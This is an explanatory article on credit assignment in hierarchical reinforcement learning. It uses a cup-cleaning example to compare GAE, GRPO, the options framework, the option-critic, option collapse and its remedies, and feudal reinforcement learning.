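# Credit assignment in hierarchical reinforcement learning

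## What does a hierarchy add to the problem of assigning credit?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and observes the new state. It sometimes also receives a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, from the first state to the last.

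In many tasks the only reward comes at the end, after dozens of decisions, and it doesn't show which of them mattered. Credit assignment means working out how much each decision contributed to a reward, so that learning can make that decision more or less likely. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that any one success involves a vast number of internal decisions.

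Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels. An upper level sets a sub-goal, such as reaching a doorway, and a lower-level sub-policy picks the individual actions to reach it. Much of the earlier work concerned simulated robots and games. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to language models that browse the web, call tools or write code over many turns. A turn is one complete response from the model followed by the environment's reply. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that such trajectories last from 10 to more than 100 turns.

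### The cup and the cabinet

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) inspected successful trajectories of language-model agents that had learned without an explicit hierarchy. The long runs of actions still fell into segments, with the agent pursuing one sub-goal for several turns in each. For example, when told to "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", the agent locates the cup, cleans it and then places it in the cabinet.

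A simplified version of that task makes each method's arithmetic easy to follow. The agent has six turns, two for each sub-goal. It finds the cup by walking to the counter and picking the cup up, cleans it by going to the sink and washing it, and places it by opening the cabinet and putting the cup inside. The agent receives a reward of 1 after turn six if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result.

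In one failed attempt, the agent's first four turns go well, then it opens the wrong cabinet at turn five and leaves the cup there at turn six. Anyone watching could identify the mistake, but the learning algorithm receives only a reward of zero for the attempt.

### Returns, values and advantages

The return from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end, with a discount on later ones:

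$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at turn six is worth about 0.59 at turn one. When $\gamma = 1$, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value. The cup example uses $\gamma = 1$ to keep the numbers simple.

The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and a critic is a learned model that estimates it. If the agent first takes a particular action $a$ and follows its policy afterwards, the expected return is $Q(s,a)$. The advantage is the difference:

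$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action's advantage is positive if the action does better than the policy's average in that state and negative if it does worse. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines whether the agent gets the reward. Every later action has an advantage of zero, even when the agent gets the reward.

For each action in a trajectory, policy-gradient methods compute the change in the policy's parameters that would make the action more likely and multiply it by the advantage, so a negative advantage makes the action less likely. The true advantage is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

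One estimate waits for the full return and subtracts the critic's value, giving $G_t - V(s_t)$. A poor critic does not bias the resulting update, but any single estimate is noisy, because the return from turn one also reflects everything the agent did in turns two to six. Bootstrapping instead uses the estimated value of a later state in place of the return that actually followed. Over a single turn this gives

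$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is much steadier, and misleading wherever the critic is inaccurate. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regard bias as the worse fault of the two. Noise costs extra samples, whereas bias can leave the algorithm at a poor solution however many samples it gets.

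Their generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, covers the whole range between these estimates:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only the first term remains, which is one-turn bootstrapping. At 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel out, leaving the full return minus $V(s_t)$. Raising $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend less on the critic and more on whatever happened to follow, which reduces bias but increases variance.

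Suppose a critic estimates the chance of success at 0.5 at the start of the failed attempt, and the estimate rises as the agent finds and washes the cup, then falls sharply once the agent opens the wrong cabinet. The advantages are then as follows.

| Turn | Action | Critic's value before the turn | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks to the counter | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.14 | −0.50 |
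| 2 | picks up the cup | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.60 |
| 3 | goes to the sink | 0.7 | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
| 4 | washes the cup | 0.8 | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.80 |
| 5 | opens the wrong cabinet | 0.9 | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| 6 | leaves the cup there | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages match what an observer would conclude. With $\lambda = 1$, washing the cup gets a lower advantage than walking to the counter, because the critic's estimate of success was higher by then and the return was still zero. The good result at $\lambda = 0$ depends entirely on the critic. If the critic had returned 0.5 in every state, the first five turns would have had an advantage of zero and turn six would have received the whole −0.5, so opening the wrong cabinet would have gotten no blame.

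### One number for a whole attempt

Researchers training language models adopted many of these techniques through proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), multiplies each action's estimated advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio to a narrow range, for example 0.8 to 1.2, so that pushing the policy beyond that range does not improve the objective.

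PPO normally needs a critic, and for a language model that is expensive. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, note that the critic is typically another model of about the same size as the policy. It is also hard to train well when the reward arrives only on the last token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Their alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. The policy attempts the same problem $G$ times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$,

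$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This original version divides by the group's standard deviation. The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. For agents, a whole trajectory counts as one attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives four to eight as the typical group size, since long trajectories take a lot of resources to produce.

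In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small there. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses only the reward minus the group mean. It also removes GRPO's division by response length, which reduced the penalty per token for long failed responses.

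If two of four attempts at the cup task succeed, the mean reward is 0.5, so every turn of the failed attempt gets an advantage of −0.5 before scaling, or −1 after dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5. The four correct turns, from walking to the counter to washing the cup, get the same advantage as opening the wrong cabinet.

The reverse error occurs in the successful attempts, where every turn gets +0.5. In an example from *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent makes a mistake and later corrects it, and the mistake earns the same credit as the correction. If all four attempts fail, all the advantages are zero, even if one attempt got as far as a clean cup and the others never found one. *T2SPO* (2026) notes that this loss of signal occurs whenever the outcomes in a group are equal.

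GAE would give the same figures at $\lambda = 1$ with the critic that returned 0.5 in every state, and the weakness is this use of one value for every state. The group average is a fair estimate of the value of the starting state, which all four attempts share. But by turn five one agent may be holding a clean cup while another is still opening drawers, and the group average is then the value of neither state. *Back to the Definition* (2026) tries to fix this mismatch.

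Uniform credit is more reasonable than it looks, though. If all four attempts found and washed the cup equally well, those turns get −0.5 twice and +0.5 twice, and the updates roughly cancel. They should cancel, because turns that go well in every attempt cannot be the reason two of them failed. But two attempts rarely match word for word, so the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise in the update, which gets worse as trajectories grow longer. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) studies one source of this noise, the routine turns that add variance to the update but no expected signal.

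In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often the penalty falls on good steps when agents answer questions through a series of searches. A penalized search counted as likely correct if every document it returned also appeared in successful attempts at the same question. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of penalized intermediate steps met this criterion, and wrongful penalties were more common in the early rounds. The criterion only approximates correctness, and the percentage overstates what the agent unlearns because similar searches also earn positive credit in successful attempts. Still, the figure means that a large part of the negative signal discourages steps the agent should keep.

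### What the second level changes

If the agent also has an upper level that announces a sub-goal at turns one, three and five, there are three decisions to credit in addition to the same six actions. When the sub-goals are part of the model's output, GRPO gives all nine decisions −0.5. Splitting the agent into two levels therefore doesn't improve credit assignment by itself, and it raises a question that doesn't arise with a single level.

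Suppose a cup belongs in the cabinet by the sink, but the agent opens the one by the stove. The upper level may have chosen the right cabinet as the sub-goal and the sub-policy gone to the wrong one, or the upper level may have chosen the wrong cabinet and the sub-policy followed the sub-goal correctly. The actions and final reward are the same in both cases. Learning should make the action less likely and leave the sub-goal alone in the first case, but make the sub-goal less likely and preserve the sub-policy's tendency to follow sub-goals in the second. An update that blames the wrong level teaches the upper level to avoid a good sub-goal or the sub-policy to ignore its sub-goals. The same confusion can arise after a success, when the sub-policy departs from a bad sub-goal and the upper level is credited for choosing it.

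Peng and colleagues describe the dependence as mutual. The sub-goal determines which actions are appropriate over the following turns, and the quality of those actions determines whether the sub-goal proves useful. Separating the effects of the two requires information beyond the final reward, such as what the sub-goal was and whether the agent reached it. A critic can take this information as an input, or a process reward (a reward for an intermediate step) can score it. In the cup example, this information would be enough, because the sub-policy reached its sub-goal in one case and missed it in the other.

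The other complication is that an action takes one turn, while a sub-goal lasts for a segment of varying length. Finding the cup may take two turns in one kitchen and nine in another, so the upper level might make its second decision at turn three in the first kitchen and turn ten in the second. A method that credits the upper level has to add up the rewards over the whole segment and bootstrap from the state in which the segment ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of that state is multiplied by 0.81 after two turns and by only 0.39 after nine. The options framework, the classic formal treatment of decisions that last for several steps, includes these calculations. The agent also has to decide when to switch sub-goals. If it heads for the cabinet before washing the cup, it may have chosen good sub-goals but dropped one too early.

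In return, a hierarchy is supposed to put fewer decisions between a choice and its reward. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) list this among the claimed benefits in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* Episodes are effectively shorter for the upper level, so rewards should propagate faster. In the cup task, three upper-level decisions cover six actions. If each sub-goal took twenty turns, the same three decisions would cover sixty.

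How much that helps depends on the estimator. With one-turn bootstrapping, the effect of a reward moves back by about one decision each time the algorithm goes through the trajectory in order. It would need six passes to reach the first action in the cup task and three to reach the first sub-goal. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) shows that a one-step update at an upper level works like a conventional update over many steps with skip connections, which link distant states directly regardless of the actions in between. With the full return, the reward reaches every decision at once, so a hierarchy can't make it arrive sooner. Any gain would have to come from lower noise, since each upper-level choice shares the outcome with two others instead of five.

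A shorter list of decisions could also make mistakes easier to find. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent to a researcher whose experiment has failed. The researcher does better to review the main choices, such as how to prepare the data, than to go through every keystroke. Knowing which segments were completed then narrows the search for smaller errors. In the cup example, the agent found and washed the cup, so the mistake is in the last segment and only two actions need checking.

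A hierarchy shortens the credit assignment problem only for the upper level. The sub-policies still take all six actions and need their own learning signal. Nachum and colleagues point out that when the agent can observe the full state, a policy that decides afresh at every step can already be optimal, so a hierarchy does not make better behavior possible in principle. Any benefit has to come from easier learning, which depends on the sub-goals suiting the task. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poorly matched division can slow learning or lead to a worse policy. For example, if the upper level could only ask for "the kitchen tidy", it would have a single decision to credit, but the sub-policy would still have to assign credit across all six turns.

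## In the options framework, how does the final reward reach each sub-policy?

The options framework lets an upper level choose a whole sub-policy in the way a simpler agent chooses an action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option $o$ by three components:

- an initiation set $I_o$, the states in which the option may start
- a sub-policy $\pi_o(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while the option is running
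- a termination function $\beta_o(s)$, the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$

One published example is an option for opening a door, whose sub-policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The termination function ends the option when the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states with a door. In the cup task, the cleaning option can start in any state where the agent holds a dirty cup. Its sub-policy has the agent go to the sink and wash the cup, and $\beta_o$ is 0 until the cup is clean and 1 from then on.

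A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the upper level can choose from both actions and longer options. It chooses using a policy over options, $\mu(o \mid s)$. In the usual scheme, known as call-and-return, the upper level picks an option, lets it run until it stops, and then picks again.

### Decisions of uneven length

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each decision lasts one step and the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward. With options, a decision lasts as long as the option runs. Partway through an option, the state alone is also no longer enough to predict what the agent will do next. An agent in the kitchen with a cup may be about to put it down or carry it to the sink, depending on which option is running.

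When the upper level chooses an option, the outcome is predictable again, because the state and the option together determine the probabilities of where the option will stop, how much reward the agent will collect on the way and how many steps that will take. A process like this, in which decisions are Markov but last a variable number of steps, is called a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues showed that any MDP combined with a fixed set of options forms one, so existing learning methods for such processes apply to options.

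One of those methods is a version of Q-learning, which learns the value of each choice directly from experience. It makes one update each time an option stops:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^{k}\max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state where the option started, $s'$ the state where it stopped, $k$ the number of steps it lasted and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The term $r$ is the sum of the rewards along the way, each discounted back to the option's start. The maximum is the estimated value of the best option available in $s'$. The update therefore bootstraps across the option's whole duration, and $\gamma^k$ discounts for that time.

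In the cup task, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, so each new estimate replaces the old one. All values start at zero, and the agent succeeds three times in a row. On the first pass, finding and cleaning the cup bring no reward and lead to states with a value of zero, so their values stay at zero. Placing the cup takes two turns and earns the reward on the second, so its value becomes 0.9. On the second pass, cleaning the cup leads to a state with a value of 0.9 two turns later, so its value becomes 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. On the third pass, the value of finding the cup becomes 0.81 × 0.729 ≈ 0.590.

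| Successful pass | Find the cup | Clean it | Place it | Earliest action with a value in flat one-step learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | turn 6 (1.0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.9 | turn 5 (0.9) |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.729 | 0.9 | turn 4 (0.81) |

A flat agent, one without a hierarchy, needs six passes to give turn one a value, and that value is also 0.590. The options change how fast the agent reaches this estimate, but not the estimate itself.

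Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. They built eight options by hand, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two doorways. They planned by value iteration, which in each round recomputes every state's value from the values of the states it leads to. With single moves, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round. With the options, every state in the rooms next to the goal had an accurate value after one round, and every state in the grid did after two.

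The goal in that test was a doorway, which suited the options. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the options alone could not fully solve the task, so the planner also needed single moves. Values then spread cell by cell for two rounds until they reached a doorway, and room by room after that.

The agents that learned by trial and error with the update above also reached the goal sooner with options, even in their first episode. This first-episode gain comes from exploration, since each option carries the agent across a room. Credit assignment can't explain it, because no reward had arrived yet. When the goal was in the middle of a room, agents restricted to the doorway options did worse than the others in the long run.

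### Looking inside an option

The update above assigns credit to the choice of an option but doesn't improve the option's sub-policy. Suppose the placing option's sub-policy opens the wrong cabinet on the fourth attempt. The reward is zero, and the value of placing the cup falls from 0.9 to 0. The upper level becomes less likely to choose that option, even though placing the cup was the right thing to attempt, and the sub-policy is just as likely to open the wrong cabinet next time. With a smaller learning rate, the value would settle near 0.9 times the option's success rate, which is a fair rating of the option as it stands, but the sub-policy still wouldn't improve.

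Sutton and colleagues first looked inside options to decide when to abandon them. At every step, the agent can compare the value of continuing with the current option, $Q(s,o)$, with the value of letting the upper level choose afresh:

$$V(s) = \sum_{o'} \mu(o' \mid s)\, Q(s,o')$$

If $V(s)$ is higher than the value of continuing the current option, the agent interrupts the option. With correct values, this provably never lowers the expected return, and it raises the return from any state where the agent has some chance of interrupting this way. In a navigation task with seven landmarks, an agent that followed each option all the way to its landmark took 600 steps to reach the goal. With interruption, it cut the corners and took 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible path.

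Interruption requires option values at every state an option passes through, and the option-level update only improves the value at the state where the option began. Intra-option learning makes an update after every step instead:

$$Q(s_t,o) \leftarrow Q(s_t,o) + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \gamma\, U(s_{t+1},o) - Q(s_t,o)\right]$$

$$U(s,o) = \bigl(1-\beta_o(s)\bigr)\,Q(s,o) + \beta_o(s)\max_{o'} Q(s,o')$$

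$U(s,o)$ is the value of arriving in state $s$ with option $o$ still running. The option continues with probability $1-\beta_o(s)$. Otherwise, it stops and the upper level picks the best available option.

The agent can apply this update to every option whose sub-policy would have taken the same action, whether or not it chose that option. If it walks to the sink to wash a cup, it can also learn about an option for filling a kettle. Sutton and colleagues' agent learned the values of the doorway options while moving at random through the four rooms, without ever selecting one. The method requires an option's actions and stopping rule to depend only on the current state, which excludes an option that stops after ten turns.

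One-step updates are slower, since the reward again takes six passes to reach turn one. Sutton and colleagues describe another way to use the same experience that keeps the longer jump. An option that depends only on the current state behaves as if it had started afresh in each state it passes through, so each of those states can be updated directly from the state where the option stopped.

All these methods learn the values of the options but leave the sub-policies as the designer wrote them. To improve a sub-policy, Sutton and colleagues gave it a separate reward for reaching its own sub-goal.

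### The option-critic

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, instead trained the sub-policies and termination functions on the reward of the task itself. The designer only has to choose the number of options. The critic estimates the value of each action in the context of the option that is running:

$$Q(s,o,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_t + \gamma\, U(s_{t+1},o) \;\big|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a\,\bigr]$$

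The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the rewards and next states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $U$ is the value on arrival defined above, with $V(s)$ in place of the maximum so that the definition holds for any upper-level policy. Averaging $Q(s,o,a)$ over the sub-policy's actions gives $Q(s,o)$.

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the sub-policies. The intra-option policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change them to increase the expected return:

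$$\sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q(s,o,a)$$

The weight $d(s,o)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ while running option $o$, with later visits discounted. The derivative describes how a small change in the parameters alters the probability of action $a$. In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues subtracted $Q(s,o)$ from $Q(s,o,a)$ to reduce noise. Each action is then weighted by the difference between its value and the option's average value in that state.

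In the cup task, suppose the placing option opens the right cabinet 80% of the time and then always succeeds, while the wrong cabinet always leads to failure. At turn five, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the right cabinet has a value of 0.9, the wrong one 0, and the option as a whole 0.72. Opening the right cabinet gets an advantage of +0.18 and opening the wrong one gets −0.72, so the penalty for the mistake now goes to the sub-policy that made it.

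Credit also passes between options. Washing the cup brings no immediate reward, but $U$ includes the value of whatever follows the cleaning option, so eventual success makes washing more likely. If the option were trained only on a reward for its own sub-task, that later success wouldn't affect what it learns.

However, the gradient contains no term for a sub-goal set by the upper level. An option here is just a numbered sub-policy, which an observer might later name "place the cup". If the upper level picks an option that heads for the wrong cabinet, the update can teach that sub-policy to head for the right one. This helps the agent get the reward, but it doesn't teach sub-policies to follow sub-goals, and what an option does can change during training.

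The termination function gets its own gradient. The value on arrival can also take the form

$$U(s',o) = Q(s',o) - \beta_o(s')\,A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

where $A(s',o)$ is the advantage of continuing with option $o$ over choosing afresh. Raising the probability of stopping by a small amount changes the value on arrival by that amount times $-A$. With $\varphi$ for the parameters of the termination functions, adding up this effect over all arrivals gives the termination gradient theorem:

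$$-\sum_{s',o} d'(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \varphi}\, A(s',o)$$

The weight $d'(s',o)$ measures how often the agent arrives in $s'$ with $o$ still running, again discounting later arrivals. The option becomes less likely to stop in $s'$ if continuing is better than choosing again, and more likely to stop if continuing is worse. This is a gradual form of interruption. HiPER also uses a switching advantage, for language-model agents.

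The critic in Bacon and colleagues' algorithm learns by one-step intra-option updates, so credit reaches the turns inside each option but moves back only one turn at a time. It therefore spreads more slowly than in the option-level method, which needs only three passes.

### What the option-critic learned

Bacon and colleagues returned to the four rooms, this time without giving the agent any ready-made options. A move failed with probability one third, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal from a doorway to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic recovered from the change faster than two flat agents, though it had learned the original task at about the same speed. The advantage therefore came from reusing options after the goal moved, and the results on the original task did not show that the hierarchy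 had sped up credit assignment. The options tended to stop near doorways, although Bacon and colleagues had not specified doorways as sub-goals.

A second test used Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target worth 10,000 points. The agent loses 5 points for each push and 1 point for each step without a push. With two, three or four options, it learned a nearly optimal set within 40 episodes.

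In four Atari games, the agent learned eight options directly from the screen, using the same settings for each game. It outscored DQN, a flat agent based on a deep neural network, in Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon, but not in Ms. Pacman. When Bacon and colleagues allowed only two options in Seaquest, one specialized in moving up and the other in moving down.

In the Atari experiments, however, Bacon and colleagues found that the termination gradient tended to shorten options over time, so they added a constant of 0.01 to the advantage of continuing an option.

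### Why options collapse

The shrinking follows from the termination gradient. Suppose the upper level is greedy and always picks the option with the highest value. The value of choosing afresh is then $V(s) = \max_{o'} Q(s,o')$, and

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q(s,o') \le 0$$

The advantage of continuing is zero if the current option is still the best and negative otherwise, so the gradient can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Value estimates fluctuate during learning, and sooner or later another option looks slightly better in almost every state. Each time this happens, the running option's stopping probability goes up, until options last only a single step.

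Some randomness in the upper level's choices reduces this effect but does not remove it. Suppose two options have values of 0.72 and 0.70, and the upper level picks the better one except for 10% of the time, when it picks at random. The expected value of choosing again is then 0.719. The better option has an advantage of only +0.001 and the weaker one has an advantage of −0.019, so the push to stop the weaker option is nineteen times as strong as the push to continue the better one.

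Maximizing return does not prevent this, because a flat policy can already be optimal and an agent therefore loses no achievable reward by giving up long options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained to maximize return tend to disappear in the long run. But the agent does lose the benefit of long options for credit assignment. Once every option lasts one step, $\gamma^k$ is just $\gamma$, the upper level makes six decisions in the cup task instead of three, and the reward needs six passes to reach the first decision.

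Options can also collapse without a greedy upper level. In *Options of Interest*, Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020) trained option-critic agents in the four rooms with a fixed upper level that picked options uniformly at random. The termination functions started at zero, but the options still ended up stopping everywhere.

Klissarov and colleagues also describe the opposite form of collapse, in which a single option runs through every episode. The agent is then effectively flat, and the parameters of its other options go unused. In *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute both forms to uneven training, in which the policy settles too early on whatever earned reward first and the options lose their variety.

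### Charging for each switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, encouraged the agent to stay with its current option by penalizing each switch with a deliberation cost $\eta$. They argued that choosing an option takes computation, while continuing with one takes almost none. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, the average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. This average falls from $\eta$ for a one-step option to about $0.11\,\eta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.9$.

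In the termination gradient, the cost appears as a margin added to the advantage:

$$-\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \varphi}\,\bigl(A(s',o)+\eta\bigr)$$

With the deliberation cost $\eta$ included, the probability of stopping rises only if choosing again is better than continuing by more than $\eta$. Suppose two options have values of 0.72 and 0.70, the upper level is greedy, and the cost is 0.05. Choosing again then gains at most 0.02, which is less than the cost, so whichever option is running becomes more likely to continue. The constant that Bacon and colleagues had added has the same effect, and the deliberation cost gives a reason for it.

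Harb and colleagues tested the deliberation cost on four Atari games, training for up to 80 million frames. They built their agent on A3C, a flat method that runs many copies of an agent in parallel. Without the cost, the probability of an option stopping rose to 100% very quickly. Higher costs lowered this probability by amounts that varied between games. In the maze game Amidar, options then lasted a long time and stopped mainly at intersections, where the agent has to choose a direction.

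They tried two versions of the cost. One counts only the current switch, and the other also counts expected future switches. The table shows the flat agents' scores and some of the settings.

| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (flat) | 739.5 | 6,012 | 401 | 19,950 |
| A3C (flat) | 283.9 | 6,723 | 551.6 | 28,765.8 |
| Options, no cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
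| Current switch only, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Current switch only, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| Future switches too, η = 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| Future switches too, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

When the penalty for switching options counted only the current switch, agents with a penalty of 0.02 scored higher than agents with no penalty in all four games, and more than seven times as high in Hero. The agents whose options had collapsed also played much worse, even though collapse is harmless in theory.

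With that same setting, the agent beat A3C, a flat agent, only in Amidar, although the A3C scores came from different starting positions and may not be directly comparable. The scores also vary erratically with the cost. When the agent counted future switches, its score in Hero was zero at a cost of 0.005 and 13,835 at 0.010. Each setting has a single score with no measure of spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The results are good evidence that the cost keeps options long, but weaker evidence that agents with long options outperform flat agents.

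The right cost also depends on the task, because the margin's effect depends on its size relative to the values it is added to. Games with many large rewards need a larger cost. If the cost is too high, no alternative is good enough to justify a switch, and the agent tends toward running one option forever. In their 2025 survey, Klissarov and colleagues still list a more general solution to option collapse as an open problem.

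As a different remedy, Khetarpal and colleagues learned an interest function $I_o(s)$, a soft version of the initiation set, which Bacon and colleagues had assumed to include every state. They made the probability of choosing an option proportional to $I_o(s)\,\mu(o \mid s)$. The gradient for the interest function, like the other two, comes from the task's reward, and it makes an option more likely to start in states where that option has a high value.

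In the four rooms, the options came to specialize in different rooms, and when they stopped also depended mostly on the room. Over 70 runs, the agent with interest functions reached the goal in about 100 fewer steps than the plain option-critic. The benefit was clearest when tasks changed. On a simulated running robot, the flat method PPO learned to run forward better than either option-based agent. When the reward switched to running backward, the agent with interest functions adapted fastest and reached the highest score.

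### Recent work

Newer methods still learn options from task reward, but they add constraints or extra rewards to keep the options from degenerating. In Li and colleagues' method, the upper level chooses an option at every step, based on the state and the previous option. An option continues if it is chosen again, so the method needs no separate termination function. The training objective adds entropy terms, which reward the agent for varying its choices, and a term that favors options with a close statistical link to the agent's behavior. The algorithm also learns from stored experience, whereas many earlier methods needed new experience for every update.

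They report that the method significantly outperformed strong baselines on simulated locomotion. They also applied it to language models, where each option represents a reasoning step that the model carries out without writing it down. Worked solutions provide the initial set of options, and the method achieved competitive results on logical reasoning tests. In both settings, the added terms also shape what each option does, so the final reward is no longer the only source of credit.

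*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the option-critic's two gradients to mixture-of-experts models, neural networks that send each input to a few of many specialized parts. As elsewhere, the termination gradient prolongs the current option if that option's value is higher than the expected value of choosing again.

*OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the number of decisions that share the final reward, from hundreds of motor commands per attempt to a few choices. The robot starts from one successful demonstration, which a language model divides into ordered stages, such as reaching for an object and then moving it to a target. Each stage is an option. When a stage begins, the policy chooses how long it will last and how to shift or rotate the demonstrated motion to fit the objects' new positions. PPO trains these choices on a reward for success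 at the end of the task.

The fixed order removes the incentive behind collapse. When one stage stops, the next on the list always begins, so stopping early doesn't let the robot pick something better. If the language model has split a movement into more stages than it needs, the policy can shrink the extra ones to almost nothing without harm.

On 15 simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the robot succeeded 67.3% of the time with untrained stage lengths and no learned adjustment to the motion. Learning the stage lengths raised this to 89.7%, and learning to adjust the motion as well raised it to 92.7%. The last figure is somewhat optimistic because it averages the best results within 200,000 interactions per task. The large gain from learning stage lengths alone means that a reward at the very end was enough for the robot to learn when to end each stage.

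The tradeoff is that the robot doesn't learn most of what the option-critic tries to learn. It doesn't choose the order of its options, and within a stage it follows the adjusted motion without responding to what happens. Success rates were lowest on the tasks that need continual correction, at 75.2% for Soccer and 56.8% for Stick Pull.

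## What happens when a sub-policy is rewarded only for its own sub-task?

The option-critic trains every sub-policy on the reward for the whole task. An older approach, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), hides that reward from the lower level. It models an agent on a feudal estate, where a manager sets the tasks and rewards for the level below it and has its own set by the manager above. Only the lowest level acts in the environment. With two levels, one manager chooses the sub-goals, and the workers, which are the sub-policies, carry them out.

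Under reward hiding, a worker is rewarded for reaching its sub-goal, whether or not this helps the manager. A worker that misses its sub-goal gets no reward, even if its actions complete the whole task. Information hiding limits what each level can observe. A worker observes its own sub-goal but not the larger goal behind it. The manager observes the environment only in as much detail as it needs to set sub-goals, and it doesn't observe how a worker reached one. It still needs information about whether the worker succeeded and the cost of the attempt.

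A worker receives its sub-goal as part of its input and learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward for that input, so it doesn't need to be able to interpret the sub-goal at the start. Workers can therefore become competent before the agent has ever completed the whole task. In the cup task, GRPO learns nothing from a group of four failed attempts, but a feudal agent can still learn from them how to wash a cup.

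### The failed attempt under feudal rewards

Suppose each worker receives a reward of 1 for reaching its sub-goal and 0 otherwise, while the manager receives the final reward. In the failed attempt, the cup ended up in the wrong cabinet, either because the manager chose that cabinet as the sub-goal or because the worker did not follow a correct sub-goal.

| Level | GRPO advantage (unscaled) | Feudal reward if the manager chose the wrong cabinet | Feudal reward if the worker ignored the sub-goal |
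|---|---|---|---|
| Worker that found the cup | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker that cleaned it | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker that placed it | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Manager | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The workers that found and cleaned the cup keep their full reward in both cases. If the manager chose the wrong cabinet, the placing worker also keeps its reward, and only the manager's reward reflects the failure.

If the worker ignores a correct sub-goal, it loses its own reward, but the manager's return is still zero. In Dayan and Hinton's agent, a manager updated its values only when the levels below had done what it ordered. It learned only from their "honest labour", so it would not learn to avoid the right cabinet here. However, the rule discards information, since an order that workers keep failing to carry out may be a bad one.

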